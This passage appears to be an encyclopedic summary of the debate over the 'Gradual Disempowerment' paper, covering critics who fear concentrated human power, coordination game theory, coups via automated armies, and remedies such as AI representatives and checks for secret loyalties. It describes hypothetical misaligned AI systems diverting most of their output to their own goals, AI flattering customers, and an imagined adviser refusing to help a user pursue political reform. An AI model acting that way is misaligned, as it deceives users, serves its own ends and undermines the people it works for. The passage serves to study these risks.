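By signing the original paper, Kulveit, Krueger, Ammann and Turan endorsed the need for international coordination, but not necessarily Duvenaud's stronger claim about lasting good outcomes or Douglas's friendly Leviathan. Kulveit, Krueger and Duvenaud commented on Douglas's May 2025 post, but Douglas wrote it alone. Kulveit asked whom an automated state obeys. He was discussing national governments, but the question applies equally to an automated world authority. Ammann, who works at the British research funding agency ARIA, discussed coups and checks and balances with Rose Hadshar in *checks balances and power concentration*, an episode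 of the research group Forethought's podcast.

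## Critics who see concentrated human power as the greater danger, and the authors' replies

Several critics accept that AI could strip most people of influence but doubt that everybody would lose it. They expect that if AI systems do what their operators intend, a small group of owners, executives or officials will end up controlling them. If they are right, such a group would badly want to capture any body strong enough to limit AI worldwide.

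### Why people who want power might keep it

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised the main objection in the forum discussion that followed the paper's release. He supposes that developers have solved single-single alignment and that aligned AI costs little more to use than other AI. A minister or shareholder can then ask an AI adviser whether a planned reform will leave them powerless, and will choose a different reform if the answer is yes. This requires no cooperation, since each person is only protecting their own position. Greenblatt worries that some people will use AI to seize power from the rest, but he thinks that danger calls for different remedies. One of the authors conceded that his objection was an obvious one and that the paper had not directly addressed it.

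Greenblatt's argument relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2019. Under this assumption, people with similar resources and loyal AI systems could copy any strategy that an AI with its own goals might use to gain long-term influence. For example, if the rogue AI invested in robot factories, a pension fund's AI could do the same. People who start with 99% of the world's resources should therefore keep about 99% of the influence.

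Copying works less well for people who would rather spend their money on other things. In Christiano's example, AI systems hold 1% of resources and devote all of it to gaining influence, while humans hold 99% and devote a tenth of it. The AI systems then account for about 9% of the total effort, so they get about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss that still leaves people with most of the influence.

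Greenblatt thought the crux of his disagreement with one of the paper's defenders was whether staying in control has a one-time cost or a recurring one. As an invented example, suppose control costs a family 20% of its wealth once, after which its investments grow as fast as everyone else's. The family's share of world wealth falls by about a fifth and stays there. If instead the family earns 4% every year while others earn 5%, its share falls to 62% of the original after 50 years and 38% after 100. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

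To illustrate a permanent disadvantage, the defender imagined two rival groups. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while the other gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first group would win but that its humans would no longer be in power. Greenblatt fairly asked why only one group could survive, since a small disadvantage would eliminate a group only if the winner took everything.

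### Whether leaders could act on good advice

Greenblatt assumes that powerful people direct the institutions they head. Kulveit doubts that they do even now. In a comment on Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he wrote that the person nominally in charge of a state or corporation often serves it more than directs it. AI systems loyal to the institution would weaken that person further.

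Davidson asked why those people wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Greenblatt likewise could not believe that very powerful people would never ask for advice until their own organisations had already deluded them. One of the authors answered by imagining how a well-behaved AI adviser might reply. The adviser confirms that the user is losing power and that only a massive reform of government would help, but says it cannot assist with anything so destabilising while government-aligned systems are watching, and offers mental health advice instead. This is a good answer for an ordinary citizen but a weaker one for a president, who could probably order the overseers to stand aside.

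Another reply is that even if leaders get good advice, they may not follow it. If escaping a multipolar trap requires large sacrifices, one of the authors wrote, people may walk into it "with eyes wide open". In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud gave the example of an approaching world war, which everyone can see coming and which efforts at prevention can make worse. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes added that an AI that follows people's wishes won't supply wisdom they lack. If half the relevant decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate an end to a race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues.

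Davidson thinks coordination would be easier than this because few people would have to agree, mainly the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of a few AI companies. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so each side could punish the other for cheating, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition helps only if the gain from cheating isn't too large. Let R be what each side gains per round when both hold back, P what each gains when both race, and T what one side gains by racing alone. If one betrayal ends cooperation for good, holding back is worthwhile when each side values the next round at least (T − R)/(T − P) times as much as the present one. With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, that fraction is 0.5. If racing alone brings a large military lead and T rises to 50, it is about 0.96. If the lead is big enough to prevent retaliation, the other side can't punish the betrayal.

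Another coauthor told Davidson that cooperation also produces a bargaining problem, because there is no clearly correct way to divide the gains. Leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting their AI systems take over afterwards. Each leader who took such a deal would put pressure on the others to do the same. Davidson himself added that one country's AI can't verify another's without access to the other's code and training data, but the second country won't grant access to an AI it hasn't verified. The treaty-enforcing AI that Wiblin described to Duvenaud would face the same problem.

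The paper's defenders also argue that competition will make it hard for people to keep making decisions themselves. If AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds, a company that waits days for the real one will lose to its competitors. Greenblatt doesn't object to handing over decisions, because he cares about "who ultimately gets to spend the profits". If people still do, he argues, they have delegated the work without giving up power.

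### The step from oligarchy to everyone losing

Another commenter in the forum discussion thought the paper's mechanisms would lead to oligarchy, and asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. The commenter argued that companies run by AI would still have owners, and that owners today get most of what their companies earn. They added that a politician could win votes by pointing out that people were starving while the economy served nobody. They asked for a simple, even caricatured, story in which every step was plausible and no human ended up with power.

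Davidson makes the economic case in more detail. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, their numbers can grow as fast as people can build computers, and competition should push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. Davidson accepts that most people may lose out, but guesses that all humans losing power even if alignment is solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

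One of the authors replied that the harm would come mainly from the combined effects of competition. An executive can close a department that is doing something harmful, but if every rival is doing the same thing to survive, closing it changes very little and may ruin the company. Politicians face similar pressures within parties, between parties and between states. The author also expected AI systems to acquire decision-making power in practice, whatever their legal rights, and thought the commenter's assumption to the contrary was the one most likely to fail first.

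Duvenaud compares future owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what the new entrepreneurs were doing, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how humans would fail to keep even a small income for ever. In August 2025 he pointed out that ordinary investors had no direct way to buy shares in Anthropic or xAI. When a coauthor made a similar point to Davidson, a commenter answered that such restrictions keep out AI systems at least as firmly as they keep out people. The restrictions favour rich humans over other humans, which supports the critics.

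The reply about competition explains how every owner could dislike where the economy is going and still be unable to change it, but not why the few richest owners would end up with nothing. The comparison with the aristocracy doesn't help much, since many aristocratic families stayed rich and the newcomers who overtook them were human. For all humans to lose, AI systems would have to gain property or legal standing, or owners would have to lose control of what their AI systems do with the money. Either could happen, but the authors have argued for these steps in much less detail than for the loss of wages.

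Davidson tried to write the missing story himself. In his version, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several blocs, and their customers prefer flattering AI to truthful AI. People come to think it fair for AI systems to pursue goals of their own, and eventually anyone who wants to compete must use systems that divert more than 99% of what they produce. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but it still depends on misaligned AI. He thought a version without misalignment was coherent but unlikely.

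The critics' own forecast is not reassuring. A participant who shared Greenblatt's view argued that whoever kept control could feed everyone for about 1% of GDP, though that would buy only very cheap staples. An opposing participant accepted that some people might stay in charge but feared there would be only one to three of them, perhaps immortal and increasingly corrupt.

### How gradual loss could prepare a coup

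Duvenaud thinks the most likely future contains both dangers. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects people to lose influence slowly until much of the army is automated, after which a coup or "some new weird quasi-cartel government" quickly takes away the rest. Today, if someone announces on the radio that they are the new president, people can call soldiers they know to check. Once a few administrators control a robot army, outsiders can't easily tell who is in charge, and whoever has the passwords doesn't need to persuade anyone.

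Ordinary politics could also lead towards repression. If 30% or 40% of people are out of work and live on state payments, Duvenaud expects many to become full-time activists, because campaigning for a larger payment would be their only way to get richer. He thinks a government would not tolerate protest on that scale and would take away the means to do it. In Canada's 2022 trucker protests, drivers blocked the capital with their own lorries, but people who no longer drive lorries for a living won't have any to protest with.

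The government would also have fully obedient AI, while Duvenaud expects everyone else to get "hobbled civilian versions". There could be a very good reason for the restrictions, such as preventing chatbots from helping to build bioweapons. But a rule against helping terrorists can expand to cover helping people organise against the government.

The two dangers reinforce each other. Automation replaces the workers and soldiers who could resist a takeover, and the people who take over can then deny everyone else the AI they would need to regain influence. Concentration can also start the process. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes how wealth buys political influence, political power brings more wealth, and control over information makes both harder to oppose. One of the authors told Greenblatt that when change is slow, it becomes hard to distinguish grabbing power from growing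 to avoid being outcompeted, since founding a company, for example, could be either.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats the public as too passive. He expects organised conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it, and cites the Luddites and recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. He also expects political systems to diverge. The European Union's labour protections may soften the shock, while the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment directly. While governments still need their citizens, resistance could force them to agree on limits, but later it could give them a reason to crack down. In China, the party that would restrain AI already holds highly concentrated power.

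### Remedies for two different dangers

In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, written in about an hour and a half in 2025, Greenblatt recommends requiring AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models. Independent firms could then compete to offer versions loyal to the user. The developer would still earn money from its model but would have less say over whose interests it served. Separate safeguards would have to block uses such as making bioweapons. A commenter objected that AI companies would keep their profits and could still hold back their best models. Greenblatt does propose more frequent releases, which would narrow the gap between public and internal systems and help people see what is coming while they can still bargain.

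Greenblatt's other main proposal is to give everyone an aligned AI representative early enough to protect their interests. The representative would invest their money competitively and warn them when, for example, voters were about to lose control of a democracy. The paper also recommends such AI delegates, but Greenblatt expects them to solve most of the problem. He gives lower priority to redistribution and to a theory of how to align whole societies, which he thinks the representatives could work on themselves.

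Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replied that states and corporations will have AI representatives too, and will pay for better ones. A person can sometimes outsmart a large company today because the company also relies on human brains. A cheap personal model would probably lose to a corporation's most expensive one. Even if every model were equally capable, a corporation could design its AI systems to work together, while millions of personal ones would serve people who want different things. Kulveit's group tried to study how AI systems of unequal ability bargain, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding.

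Kulveit still wants people to have representatives, but thinks they also need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". That addresses the weakness in Greenblatt's plan but brings back the danger of concentrated power, because a state strong enough to protect its citizens from corporations might also be able to rule without its citizens.

Davidson disagrees with the paper about whether people should keep AI out of important decisions. He thinks refusing to hand decisions to AI systems could be a grave mistake if there is strong evidence that they are deeply aligned, since people are often selfish and incompetent. He would also leave much of the work until later, because people will have time to understand a gradual problem and AI to help them solve it. Duvenaud answers this kind of patience with the example of a turkey that takes each daily feeding as evidence of the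 farmer's goodwill, until the farmer kills it.

Davidson suggests that a state could tax AI once, give everyone capital, and require them to invest it and live on the returns. People would then not depend on a new payment each year, though they would still depend on the state to protect their investments.

People who mainly fear a power grab want to stop anyone from gaining sole control of the best AI. 80,000 Hours lists measures such as checking models for secret loyalties, protecting whistleblowers, building data centres in several democracies, and giving bodies such as Congress access to capabilities too dangerous to release. It warns that government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Checks for secret loyalties would be useful whether the main danger is a power grab or gradual disempowerment, and any global regulator that relied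 on AI would need them. Spreading powerful AI more widely is a harder choice, because it weakens a would-be dictator but adds competitors to the race that Kulveit and colleagues want to slow.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts the diagnosis in "Gradual Disempowerment" and thinks its case is stronger than the authors claim. Even if everyone had a superhuman AI that obeyed them, he expects that competition would leave people without control over the decisions that matter. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that AI systems in different countries were unlikely to collude against people and that checks and balances would probably last. Mowshowitz replied that AI systems need not collude for the danger to arise, and that people can keep their influence only by working together against this competition.

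He doesn't know how they would manage it. "All known options seem horrible, perhaps unthinkably so", he writes. He expects norms against over-reliance on AI to give way to incentives. He also expects taxes on AI to run into trouble once nearly all human income comes from work that AI directs. Controlling how everyone uses AI would take coordination on an unprecedented scale and far more intrusive rules than stopping companies from building it would.

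If companies build superhuman AI anyway, Mowshowitz's fallback is to align it first and then ask it how to prevent disempowerment. That could fail if people have already done something they can't undo, such as making superhuman AI generally available. But Duvenaud thinks open models may be the only AI that is truly loyal to its users, and he would be delighted if somebody found a way to release them without also helping terrorists.
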